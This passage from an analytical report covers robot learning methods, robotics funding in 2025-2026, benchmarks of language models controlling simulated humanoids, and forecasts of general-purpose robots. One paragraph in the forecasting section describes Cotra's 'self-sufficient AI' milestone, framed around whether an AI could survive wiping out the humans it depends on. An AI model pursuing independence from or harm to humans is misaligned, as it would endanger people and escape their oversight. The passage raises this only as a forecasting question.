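The comparison with the model that had no pretraining is the most informative, because it suggests that recordings of people can replace most of the robot data for a task. GEN-1 was also faster, folding a box in 12.1 seconds, while GEN-0 and π0 took about 34 seconds on identical boxes. The company attributes the speed partly to learning from experience, so RL played a role here too, but it does not say how much each ingredient contributed.

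Generalist also filmed long runs without human intervention, including 200 boxes, 100 phones and 86 T-shirts in a row. If every attempt succeeded and nobody picked the best run, the true success rate is, with 95% confidence, at least 98.5% for boxes, 97% for phones and about 96.6% for T-shirts. These results are consistent with a rate of around 99%, although the phone and T-shirt runs alone are too short to establish it.

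These tests don't show how GEN-1 performs on tasks the company did not publish. Generalist chose the tasks and ran the tests, and it acknowledges that some others it tried did not reach 99%. If a company publishes only its best results, their average is a poor guide to how the robot would do on a new task. A 99% success rate is also too low for some uses. At that rate, a robot that folded a box every 12 seconds without a break would spoil about three an hour, which might be fine in a staffed factory but not if each failure stopped the line.

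Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, gives more evidence about generality. After a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds and no further training, the next model averaged 59% on ten tasks such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. Ten small training updates on five minutes of data per task raised this to 83%. In one test, the model had learned to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush. It swept with a banana when given one, and scooped up the block when given a dustpan. The tasks were short and simple, but the robot succeeded at new tasks more than half the time after one example, whereas learning to grasp once took months of practice.

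### Practice as a second stage

A policy that only copies people has no direct way to outdo them. Adding the robot's own attempts to the demonstrations does not help by itself, because the policy would learn to repeat its mistakes. Physical Intelligence addressed this with a method called Recap, which it used to train π∗0.6, a version of π0.6, with RL. Recap combines demonstrations with two other kinds of data. The first comes from attempts in which an operator takes over when the robot goes wrong, which supplies the examples of recovery that ordinary demonstrations lack. The second comes from attempts the robot makes alone, which a person marks as successes or failures.

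The reward is −1 for every step, with a large penalty for a failed attempt. A second network, the value function, learns to predict from the camera images how many steps remain until success. The software then scores each stretch of movement by its advantage, which measures how much better it went than expected:

advantage = (rewards over the next N steps) + (new value) − (old value)

Suppose the value function predicts 400 steps to a finished espresso. If it predicts 330 after the next 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 330 + 400 = 20, so the robot has saved 20 steps. If the robot instead spends those 50 steps picking up the coffee filter at a bad angle and the prediction rises to 500, the advantage is −50 − 500 + 400 = −150. The bad grasp gets a negative advantage immediately, even though the robot will not fail until it tries to fit the filter into the machine.

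Training then returns to imitation, but each recorded action now has a text label, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". Human corrections are always labeled positive. The model learns what both kinds of action look like, and when it runs, the software gives it the positive label.

Amin and colleagues tested this on making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes for a factory. They measured throughput, the number of successful completions per hour, because a robot can be reliable and still too slow to be useful. Practice more than doubled throughput on espresso and on the hardest laundry item, a button-up shirt, and roughly halved the failure rate on both. Success rates were above 90% on every task except folding varied laundry.

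The amount of practice was modest. For T-shirts and shorts, the robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds without human corrections, and throughput rose by 50%. For boxes, each round included 600 attempts without corrections and 360 with them. Throughput fell after the first round but had doubled by the end. In another test, the team focused on a specific fault, folding a shirt with its collar face down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. Attempts were limited to 200 seconds, so each of these rounds took at most 33 hours of robot time. Google's arms had needed about 800 hours to learn grasping, but they had started almost from nothing.

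Amin and colleagues also tried PPO, the algorithm OpenAI had used for InstructGPT, on the same data, but the resulting policy was barely better than the one they started from. PPO works best with fresh attempts from the current policy, and it requires the probability of each action, which is hard to compute for a flow-matching model. The revival of RL in language models therefore gave robotics a general approach, but not an algorithm it could use unchanged.

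The company's accounts differ on some results. The paper reports that the robot made espresso for 13 hours, while the company's post says it worked from 5:30 in the morning until 11:30 at night, or 18 hours. The post also says that practice more than doubled the success rate for espresso. That is hard to reconcile with the paper, which reports that practice halved failures and brought the success rate above 90%, so the rate must have started above 80%. The paper's more modest figures are probably safer to rely on.

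### Fast practice on the hardest step

Retraining a model with billions of parameters is slow, and often only one step of a task needs improvement. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) describes a way for a robot to practise just that step. The large model's weights stay fixed during practice, and it compresses its observations into a summary. A small network receives this summary along with the large model's proposed action, and learns to adjust the action. Because the small network updates hundreds of times a second, the robot can improve after every attempt.

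Across four tasks, including driving a tiny screw and fastening a zip tie, this method made the most precise step up to three times faster. The result was clearest for plugging in an Ethernet cable, where the median trial took 228 time steps with the original model, 146 with human operators and 66 with the trained policy. Half of the trained policy's trials were faster than any human demonstration, an improvement that people had expected from RL in the 2010s and that imitation alone could not deliver.

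The robot needed only 15 minutes of data for this, but the session lasted two hours because of resets and other overhead.

Practising one task at a time also produces a separate specialist model for each. Physical Intelligence added the specialists' practice data to the training data for one general model, *π0.7* (2026). The company labelled each attempt with its speed and quality, so that even poor attempts were useful. *π0.7* matched the specialists' success on espresso, box and laundry tasks, and was sometimes faster. The company credits this training recipe rather than the model's architecture, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

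π0.7 also folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms for which the company had no folding data. It did as well as experienced human operators did on their first try with those arms. Its attempt to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer was less convincing. Given only the overall instruction, the robot did part of the job after some false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. When the company searched its training data, it found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and some related ones in a public dataset, so the appliance was not entirely new. The robot combined familiar pieces in a way nobody had shown it, but still needed a person to supply the plan.

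### Learning from whole fleets

Other groups have spread practice over more robots. Wang, Li and colleagues (*Learning while Deploying*, May 2026) used RL to train one policy on 16 two-armed robots at the Chinese company AgiBot. The eight tasks included restocking groceries and brewing tea, and some took three to five minutes. The only reward was 1 for finishing a task. The policy reached an average success rate of 95%, usually after a few hours of practice. It improved most on the longest tasks, where errors from imitating demonstrations have the most time to build up.

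Part of the method helps the robot learn from rare successes. An ordinary critic estimates only the average value of an action, so it would discourage a way of pouring tea that usually fails but occasionally works very well. Wang and colleagues had their value network predict the whole range of likely outcomes, so that the robot could learn to repeat the good ones.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes 96 robots practicing with a method that is not strictly RL. When a robot fails, the software takes up to three seconds of its recording from just before the end. It then searches the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments, typically choosing ten, and trains the shared policy more heavily on what the robots did in those moments. On packing phones, success rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, or from 25 failures to 2 over 120 trials on two robots that had not supplied training data.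 Across five tasks, the final policies succeeded between 93.3% and 99.2% of the time.

In the 96-robot run, some part of the system failed every 22 minutes on average, but these failures took up only 1.3% of the robots' time. People had supplied demonstrations and corrections to get the policy started. During the run, they no longer had to demonstrate corrections, but they still labelled every result and reset every scene. This work took less skill, but a larger fleet still needed more of it.

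A learned simulator might reduce that labour. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) improved a policy using feedback from a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of actions. Average success on four real tasks rose from 43.4% to 75.1%, compared with 61.4% for π0.5. The robot still failed about half the time on one of the four tasks, pushing a T-shaped block into place.

Most developers still use practice to supplement demonstrations. The survey of VLAs describes training on demonstrations from the target robot as the default. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside users. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how these users collect demonstrations, train, test, and use the failures to decide what to record next. After four days of this, one customer had a robot smoothing the edges of spacers used in its own assembly.

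### Missing data, touch and force

Nearly all these systems learn from cameras and joint positions, so their recordings leave out what the person felt. Rodney Brooks considers this a fundamental flaw. In his essay on humanoids and dexterity, he writes that a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors and describes an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long to light a match. If people depend this heavily on touch, videos of their hands may omit the most important part of the skill.

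The robot developer Generalist blames the slow, awkward movements in remotely operated demonstrations partly on the lack of force feedback. Its wearable devices partly avoid this problem, because the people wearing them can feel what they are handling and move naturally. Their movements reflect their sense of touch even if the recording does not measure force. But a robot that copies those movements cannot tell when it is squeezing too hard unless it can see the effect.

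The Ethernet result is the best evidence so far against Brooks's argument. Plugging in a cable depends on contact that is hard to see even from the wrist cameras, yet a robot with no reported touch sensors learned to do it faster than its human operators do. With practice, a robot can apparently find movements that work without touch when the parts are rigid and always the same. This approach is much less likely to work for a ripe tomato or a stiff jar lid, where the right force differs each time and one mistake can ruin the object.

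Researchers also disagree about whether a shortage of data still limits robotics. Generalist declared in 2025 that it no longer does. In a paper about practice on real robots, As and colleagues take the opposite view, because good robot data costs orders of magnitude more than text. GEN-1's half a million hours of data come to about 57 years, while one well-known estimate puts the gap between robot data and the text used to train language models at 100,000 years. The two positions are compatible if Generalist's claim is about single tasks. An hour of robot data is now enough to teach a well-pretrained model to fold one kind of box, but nobody knows how much it would take to make a robot reliable at most of the things people do with their hands.

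## 2025 and 2026: record investment and uneven performance

Investment in robotics has grown rapidly, even though investors do not yet know how much data a general-purpose robot needs. *Robotics Funding Is Set to Nearly Triple in 2026 to $60.7 Billion* (Faisal, 2026) reports the latest count by the venture firm F-Prime. Robotics companies raised $22.1 billion in 2025 and $50.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with about $63.5 billion from 2022 to 2025 combined. These totals probably leave out China. Faisal calls them global, but those for 2022 to 2024 match F-Prime's series for the Americas, Europe and Israel.

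### A few very large deals

Other trackers count different companies but also show a record year. HeadTopics' *ロボット・フィジカルAI企業の資金調達、2026年上半期に334億ドルで2025年通年を上回る* gives figures from the database PitchBook. Minfin's *Кінець шоу з гуманоїдами* (2026), a Ukrainian opinion column, cites estimates by the consultancy McKinsey, and Xataka (2026) cites the data company Tracxn. In billions of dollars, the totals are:

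| Tracker and coverage | 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|
| F-Prime, robotics including self-driving | 22.1 | 50.7 (to September) |
| PitchBook, robotics and "physical AI" | 28.7 | 33.4 (to June) |
| Crunchbase, robotics | 15 | 18.8 (to June) |
| McKinsey, general-purpose robots only | 9 | 21 (to August) |
| Tracxn, humanoids only | – | 4.4 (to June) |

Much of this money went to a few companies. Early in 2026 the self-driving company Waymo raised $16 billion, according to F-Prime. HeadTopics lists $5 billion for the defence company Anduril; $1.75 billion for Saronic, which builds autonomous ships; $1.4 billion for Skild AI, which makes software to control many kinds of robot; and about $1 billion for Physical Intelligence. These five rounds total about $25 billion, half of F-Prime's nine-month figure if that figure includes them all.

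Investment was already concentrated in 2025, when 29 rounds of more than $150 million accounted for two-thirds of the total. The boom had not reached the youngest companies, whose rounds of $2.5 million to $15 million brought in little more than $1 billion, less than in 2021.

General-purpose robots account for a large part of the growth. Funding in F-Prime's category for humanoids and robotic foundation models reached $6.1 billion in 2025, about three times the 2024 figure, and 13 rounds made up about 95% of the 2025 total. McKinsey estimates $21 billion for the first eight months of 2026, more than F-Prime counted for all robotics in the Americas, Europe and Israel in either 2022 or 2023.

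Investors also value some of these companies very highly. In September 2025 the humanoid maker Figure raised more than $1 billion at a valuation of $39 billion, 15 times its value 19 months earlier, according to State of AI's *why we were wrong about humanoids*. The investment firm Activant Capital says Figure has no revenue yet and compares it with Fanuc, the largest maker of industrial robots, which had a market value of about $36 billion, annual revenue of about $5.5 billion and more than a million robots installed.

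### Who buys humanoids

Estimates of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 range from 19,100 to about 25,000. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Up 300%* (Koetsier, 2026) puts the figure at up to 30,000 by August. The lowest count, from the research firm Smart Analytics Global, is up from about 5,100 a year earlier, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *İnsansı robot sevkiyatları üçe katlandı*. The estimates may differ partly because trackers define humanoids differently, since the largest maker, AgiBot, also sells models on wheels.

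Chinese companies made more than 97% of the robots in the lowest count. AgiBot shipped about 8,400 and Unitree about 5,900. More than 70% went to industrial and commercial uses, up from about 50% a year earlier. That category seems broad, because the examples include greeting shoppers as well as carrying materials and sorting parts. Many factories are only trying the robots out. O'Brien (2025) reports in *Even in Silicon Valley, skepticism looms over robots* that American laboratories also use Unitree's fairly cheap humanoids to test their own software.

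Smart Analytics Global expects about 60,000 shipments and $1.6 billion in revenue for all of 2026, or about $27,000 per robot. By McKinsey's count, investors put 13 times that revenue into general-purpose robots in eight months. The two figures cover different companies. Much of the investment went to American developers that sell few robots or none, so the companies raising the most money are mostly not the ones making the sales.

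Agility Robotics rents out its humanoid, Digit, which has moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic storage boxes) at a warehouse in Georgia. *AI Is Getting a Body* (Beer, 2026) gives the price as roughly $8,500 a month, compared with about $30 an hour for a worker. At those rates, a robot that works as fast as a person is cheaper only if it runs more than about 283 hours a month. One eight-hour shift a day for 21 days is 168 hours, or about $51 an hour, so Digit saves money only where it can also work most of a second shift.

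Agility puts its cost of running the robot at $10 to $12 an hour, so it could lower the price. Beer, a robotics investor, gives these figures less weight because Agility is preparing to list on the stock market. It plans to list by merging with a SPAC, a route robotics companies had stopped using by 2023.

### Share prices and government limits

At the end of 2025, stock-market investors were as enthusiastic as venture funds. The listed Chinese robotics companies selected by F-Prime had gained about 50% on average in 12 months, and the Western ones about 30%. The only humanoid maker on the Chinese list was worth $8.2 billion, or 39 times its annual revenue of $210 million, and lost about 67 cents for every dollar of sales. Share prices of listed robot companies have since fallen.

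The Chinese government has strongly supported humanoid robots, but in November 2025 its state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, warned of a possible bubble. It said that China had more than 150 humanoid companies and that many of their products were very similar. If many of these companies went bankrupt, the technology might not slow much, because the survivors could hire their engineers and use the same suppliers.

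The US Federal Communications Commission has banned imports of new Chinese humanoids and four-legged robots. According to Xataka, American agencies fear that connected robots could be used for spying or to cause power cuts. The ban protects American manufacturers from cheaper competitors, but it may make research more expensive for laboratories that rely on Unitree's robots.

### Trials in factories

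The highest success rates come from companies' own trials. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that a humanoid running its Gemini Robotics 2.5 models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. The trial was a proof of concept, but it involved real contact and friction, which simulators model inaccurately.

The 96% success rate is for one type of job. A company planning such a trial can choose a suitable task and adapt the robot to it, so the rate is not an estimate of how the robot would do elsewhere. One attempt in 25 still fails, so if the robot handled one part a minute, a worker would have to sort out a failure about every 25 minutes.

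The precision of such a figure depends on the number of attempts. If the 96% came from 100 attempts, the true rate could be from about 90% to 98%. In a similar example from NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment*, a robot succeeds in 90% of 70 attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 80.5% to 95.9%. Narrowing that interval to about two points either way takes 1,030 attempts.

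Other companies publish output instead of success rates. F-Prime's summary of Figure's pilot at BMW gives 1,250 hours of work and more than 90,000 parts loaded, about one every 50 seconds. These figures are useful evidence of endurance, but readers can't calculate a success rate from them without knowing how often the robot failed or a person stepped in.

Robots used in industry or shown in demonstrations are also not always autonomous. Epoch AI left most industrial robots out of its review of robot capabilities because they follow scripts or people operate them remotely. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) concludes that people were almost certainly controlling the Tesla humanoids that served drinks at a 2024 event.

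### Language models in simulated bodies

General-purpose language models can now control robots by writing code. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested nine of them in November 2026 on a simulated Unitree humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. According to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, each model wrote and ran programs to direct the robot while a separate controller kept it balanced. Each model had five practice runs at each of ten household and industrial tasks and could save notes for later. The scored runs used different room layouts and lighting.

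The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of 100 scored attempts. Its official score was 71.0, because unfinished tasks could earn partial credit. If each attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the usual estimate of the uncertainty would be

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.61 ± 1.96 √(0.61 × 0.39/100) = 0.61 ± 0.096

This gives a range of about 51% to 71%. A slightly more accurate method, the Wilson interval, gives 51% to 70%.

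But success rates varied widely by task. All nine models earned full marks for walking through a warehouse around packages, while none got any laundry into a washing machine. Astra also earned full marks for playing a toy piano, using an abacus and working at a conveyor. If full marks means ten successes in ten attempts, those three tasks and the warehouse walk account for 40 of its 61 successes, and it succeeded in only 21 of 60 attempts at the other tasks.

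The 100 attempts covered only ten tasks, which is a small sample for predicting how Astra would do on a new one. If the tasks had been drawn at random from a much larger set, and Astra did equally well on each of the six harder ones, its average over the larger set could be anywhere from about 37% to 85%. More attempts at the same ten tasks would not narrow that range much.

Most of the failures involved hands. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the nine models placed five dishes in total. Whenever a model successfully moved a box to a shelf, the robot had pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. *RoboUniverse-10K* (2026) found similar problems in another simulator, where 11 models attempted 500 tasks. The main obstacles were grasping, handling soft objects and controlling objects after first contact. The gap between moving around and handling objects, seen in RL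 research after 2018, has therefore reappeared with a completely different kind of controller.

Two other tests produced much lower scores. On RoboWild, which has 341 tasks in simulation, the best model succeeded 13.28% of the time, according to Minfin. RoboWild tests general models on a wide variety of unfamiliar tasks, so the columnist warns that the score doesn't mean industrial robots do only 13% of their work. Bug's *Humanoidni roboti ne uspijevaju dovršiti skoro 90 posto kućanskih zadataka* reports that the best result on BEHAVIOR-1K, a set of 1,000 household tasks, was 12.4% in Stanford's 2026 AI Index, while leading systems reached nearly 90% on an older benchmark called RLBench. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) presents the lower figure as the failure of robots in real living rooms. However, BEHAVIOR-1K is also a simulation, so the contrast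 with RLBench is mainly between short tasks and long, varied ones.

### Why the scores cannot be ranked together

The sevenfold difference in results between Google DeepMind's robot and the best model on RoboWild does not measure their relative capability, because the factory robot had one type of job and RoboWild has 341 tasks. Even two simulated tests can differ in how much of the control they leave to the model.

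Anthropic has found that language models mostly fail when they have to control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise an already trained controller. The Artificial Analysis test did not require the models to keep the robot upright, and they might have scored far lower if it had.

A physical experiment by the group Robocurve shows how much these connections matter. Astra controlled robot arms that had to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes and an average AI cost of $164. After Robocurve let it set the speed of movements and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all 10 attempts, with a median time of 4 minutes and an average cost of about $13. With only ten attempts under each setup, the difference in success could be partly luck, but the reduction in time is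 large. Four minutes is still very slow for a job that takes a person a few seconds.

The choice of tasks can decide which system ranks first on a benchmark. RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark from several universities, has 42 tasks. Some require precise movement, and others require some general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number. An earlier version of Astra briefly ranked first, ahead of models built specially for robots. According to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, it did very well on the knowledge tasks but struggled with precise handling, which the specialised models did better. Another model might have ranked first if the benchmark had included a couple more precision tasks.

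The RoboDojo result was still surprising for a language model not designed mainly for robots. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes people using the model to paint a picture with a cheap robot arm and to slice cucumbers. The model worked out exact gripper positions itself instead of leaving them to another model. But it paused for seconds at a time between movements, which is too slow for most physical work.

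### Independent tests on physical robots

RoboArena has volunteers run pairs of policies on physical robots and report which did better, so it relies neither on simulation nor on companies judging their own robots. The formula used to score chatbots from people's preferences between their answers can also rank policies from these comparisons. The ranking is only relative, however, so the policy that wins most comparisons might finish the task nearly every time or might just fail less badly than the others.

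Small numbers of comparisons also make the rankings unreliable. A policy with a true win rate of 55% against another needs about 400 comparisons before its lead is twice the standard error. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some volunteer teams did not finish their share of the evaluations. The organisers now mark policies with few results, including one from the Chinese start-up Spirit that was competing for first place.

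An alternative is to set difficult tasks and see whether anyone can do them. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* is an interview with a roboticist who proposed 15 household challenges and saw robots complete 11 within months. He had expected that robots would need to sense force to insert a key or spread peanut butter. Physical Intelligence's robots did both using only cameras, with models trained on hundreds of demonstrations per task. This adds to the evidence from plugging in cables that Rodney Brooks overestimated how much robots need touch. However, completing a challenge doesn't show that a robot can do the task reliably, and providing hundreds of demonstrations for each task would be a lot of work for a household.

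The US standards agency NIST is designing a basic physical test for humanoids. It plans to publish the designs and give copies of the apparatus to American manufacturers and regional test centres. If several companies use the test, buyers will be able to compare robots on the same equipment, but brief standard tasks won't measure whether a robot can work unaided for a whole day.

### When 99% is not enough

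A long job makes much greater demands than a short test. If a job has n steps, each succeeds with probability p, and any failure ruins the result, the chance of finishing is

P = pⁿ

A robot that succeeds at each step 99% of the time has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 steps in a row. At 96% per step, the chance is under 2%. To finish nine times in ten, the robot could fail only about once in 950 steps. Generalist's GEN-1 achieved its 99% on complete short tasks, so the 37% figure applies to doing 100 such tasks in a row, not to folding one box.

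A robot that can recover from its mistakes is much more likely to finish a long job. Suppose it fails 1% of its steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten failures. Only one step in 1,000 then ruins the job, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from about 37% to about 90%. Teaching a robot to pick up what it has dropped may therefore be easier than preventing the last few drops. Some failures can't be repaired, however, such as a broken glass. In a separate experiment by Artificial Analysis, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once after being told that it was fragile.

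Robots' Last Exam, released in late November 2026, tests complete jobs, such as preparing a drink in a simulated café. Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports that nine language models were tested controlling a simulated two-armed robot, and none finished any of the 16 jobs. When the developers split the test into 80 short tasks, each starting from a prepared position, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 46, or 57.5%.

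The two results are more consistent than they look. If each workflow consists of five such tasks, the chance of completing all five is 0.575⁵, or about 6%. The expected result over 16 workflows would then be one success, with about a one-in-three chance of none. The same model completed 5 of the 16 when it controlled free-floating grippers instead of a robot with arms, so planning was probably a smaller problem than moving a body with limited reach.

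Real failures are not independent, although the formula assumes they are. A company quoted by Understanding Robots had a walking robot that coped with almost every floor but failed on one carpet with very high friction. Suppose a robot never fails in half of all homes and fails on 2% of steps in the other half. Its average success rate is still 99% per step, and it finishes 57% of 100-step jobs, which is better than the formula predicts. But owners of the difficult homes would see it finish only 13%.

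### Is it a bubble?

York Yang, a co-founder of the robot start-up DYNA, argues that large parts of the robotics market are a bubble. He expects the technology to work eventually, but thinks it will take longer to produce commercial value than investors assume. *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #6* largely agrees, and describes the best-known general-purpose robot companies, including Physical Intelligence, Figure and DYNA, as research labs that may run out of money before they have a product. Yang has an interest in the argument because it supports the strategy he recommends, which is to sell useful robots early and learn from the data they collect.

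Sales figures support Yang. Revenue from humanoids is small compared with the investment in them, and the companies with the highest valuations are not the ones shipping the most robots. Test results also support him, because general models are still poor at grasping and at long tasks, and companies promising general-purpose robots need models that can do both.

The main counterargument is that investors do not need the robots to be ready. State of AI, which had wrongly predicted that enthusiasm for humanoids would cool, argues that investors were also buying an option on robots becoming a major industry. If Figure has a 10% chance of success and is otherwise worth nothing, a $39 billion valuation is justified only if success would make it worth at least $390 billion, or more once investors are compensated for waiting. That is a very large number, but the market for physical labour is far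 larger than the market for today's industrial robots. The argument is weaker for the sector as a whole, since dozens of companies cannot all win the same market. By December 2025, McKinsey had counted about 50 companies that had each raised at least $100 million to develop humanoids.

Rapid progress also makes these investments more reasonable than they would have been in 2021. Robots completed most of the 15 household challenges within months, and one hour of robot data can now be enough to teach a well-pretrained model a short task. Progress in sprinting is less relevant because very few employers need it. At the humanoid games in Beijing, the best time for 100 metres fell from more than 20 seconds in 2025 to 8.86 seconds in 2026, according to Understanding AI.

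Investment and technical results indicate that the slump that followed 2021 is over, although another could follow. Investment reached a record in 2025, but the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner collapsed that year and several farm-robot companies closed. The closest precedent is self-driving cars, where investment fell steeply after 2021 even though the technology was improving. Waymo survived and now runs a growing taxi service, but F-Prime considers it the only company in the West with meaningful deployments. Investors in most of its rivals lost money even though they were right that cars would drive themselves.

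A fall in funding for general-purpose robots would probably do less damage to the rest of robotics, because defence and warehouse companies have their own customers. It also might not close many laboratories at once. By McKinsey's count, general-purpose robot companies raised about $30 billion between January 2025 and August 2026. If together they spend $10 billion a year, that will last about three years on average, but a few companies hold most of the money and the others could run out much sooner.

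## What the slump implies for forecasts of general-purpose robots

Whether funding lasts depends on when general-purpose robots arrive. Forecasters disagree about that by decades, but they are often predicting different milestones: AI that matches experts at computer work, a robot that can do most household or factory jobs, or enough robots to matter to the economy. These could be many years apart.

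### What each forecast means

The earliest forecast dates are for computer work. The AI Futures Project, a group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, forecasts when two milestones will be reached. The first, a "superhuman AI researcher", is reached roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human ones without AI. The second, "top-expert-dominating AI", could automate all white-collar work. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the group's forecasts for both to earlier dates, mainly because METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Neither milestone requires a robot, so an AI could reach both without being able to do physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

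Forecasts of AI timelines change quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. According to Wiblin, the forecasting site Metaculus had moved its estimate for general AI later during 2025, from July 2031 to November 2033. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts the direction of the November update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

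The most specific forecast for household robots comes from Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence. In the 2025 interview *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, the podcaster Patel asked him when a robot would run a house as well as a human housekeeper. Levine has in mind a robot that could handle six months or a year of cooking, laundry and shopping from a single instruction. He gave a date only after Patel had narrowed the range question by question, and he would not estimate what share of all physical work robots would do by then.

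Rodney Brooks forecasts narrower abilities, such as getting around almost any American home despite its steps and clutter. He also expects the dexterity of humanoids in use to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg responded to promises of robot surgeons and butlers.

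The most demanding milestone is "self-sufficient AI", a term from Ajeya Cotra of METR. It means AI that could maintain itself and keep growing if every human died, with robots running the mines, power plants and chip factories. Cotra wants to forecast it because an AI that still needs human workers could not survive wiping them out. She and Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who writes Understanding AI, debate when AI might reach this milestone in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*

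| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Levine, to Patel | Robot that runs a household | Median of five years, or 2030 |
| Brooks | Robot that gets around almost any US home | Expensive product no earlier than 2030, affordable one no earlier than 2035 |
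| Brooks | Humanoid dexterity close to that of human hands | Not by 2036 |
| Goldberg, in The Robot Report | Humanoids as skilled as technology leaders promise | Not within ten years of 2025 |
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | More likely than not within 10 years |
| Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Median of 50 years, under 10% within 20, and a 10–20% chance of never |

Cotra and Lee disagree about the same event, but the AI Futures Project's dates are compatible with Brooks's.

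### How earlier forecasts have done

In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers. Combining the answers gave a date by which each milestone had an even chance of being feasible:

| Milestone | Years from 2016 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop worker | 5.6 | 2022 |
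| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 8.4 | 2024 |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 11.8 | 2028 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 33.8 | 2050 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 43.4 | 2059 |

The researchers expected machines to manage the physical tasks decades before the mathematics, but the order has largely been the reverse. Robots can now fold T-shirts reliably, but the results from Physical Intelligence and Generalist do not show them folding a mixed pile of clothes as fast as a shop worker. The forecast for running may be too cautious, since a humanoid has already beaten the human record over 100 metres.

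The expected date for laundry kept moving back. In a 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the median was still five years away, although only three people answered that question. In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues conducted a much larger survey of 2,778 researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Those researchers gave laundry an even chance within ten years. They still expected the physical job of wiring a new house to come before solving a famous mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, with forecasts of 17 and 27 years respectively.

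Answers to the same survey depended heavily on how the question was worded. Respondents gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but the same chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may have thought about physical work only when asked about occupations. Respondents most often named computer and mathematical work when asked which job would be among the last that machines could do, and skilled trades were not among the top five categories.

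These errors suggest that AI researchers have little sense of how hard physical work is, but they don't show whether the 17-year forecast for house wiring is too long or too short.

Brooks has kept score of his own dated predictions since January 2018. By his count, they have held up well but were slightly too optimistic overall. In mid-2026, 18 months early, he declared two of them correct: that before 2028 no robot would physically help elderly people with several tasks, and none would be in use carrying parcels from a van into the house. He had also expected no laboratory demonstration before 2026 of a robot that can get around almost any home, and says there still hasn't been one. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 did work in unfamiliar homes in 2025, but it was on wheels and couldn't have climbed stairs.

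This is a better record than the surveys', but most of these predictions take the form "no earlier than". Such a prediction fails only if something happens early, so it is equally correct whether the event comes in 2029 or 2060. Brooks has done worse with deadlines. For example, he predicted frequent suborbital tourist flights by 2026, and they will not arrive by then. He also said that no driverless taxi service would offer a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, but most passengers would probably say that Waymo does. Brooks objects that remote staff guide the cars through situations they can't handle and gig workers come out to close doors left open. He describes the service fairly, but people can still buy the rides. Household robots may also arrive with remote human help, several years before they can manage without it.

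In 2025 Levine also hoped that within one or two years a robot would be doing a job people really wanted done. By October 2026 a customer of Physical Intelligence was using a robot to smooth the edges of spacers, so his forecast was roughly right, though the job was very narrow.

### Past disappointments and Moravec's paradox

The simplest argument for delay is that robots have usually taken longer than expected. Brooks first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987, and rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012. In 2026 Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. Lee visited Starship's delivery robots six years before the debate with Cotra and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, human labour and thin profit margins held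 them back.

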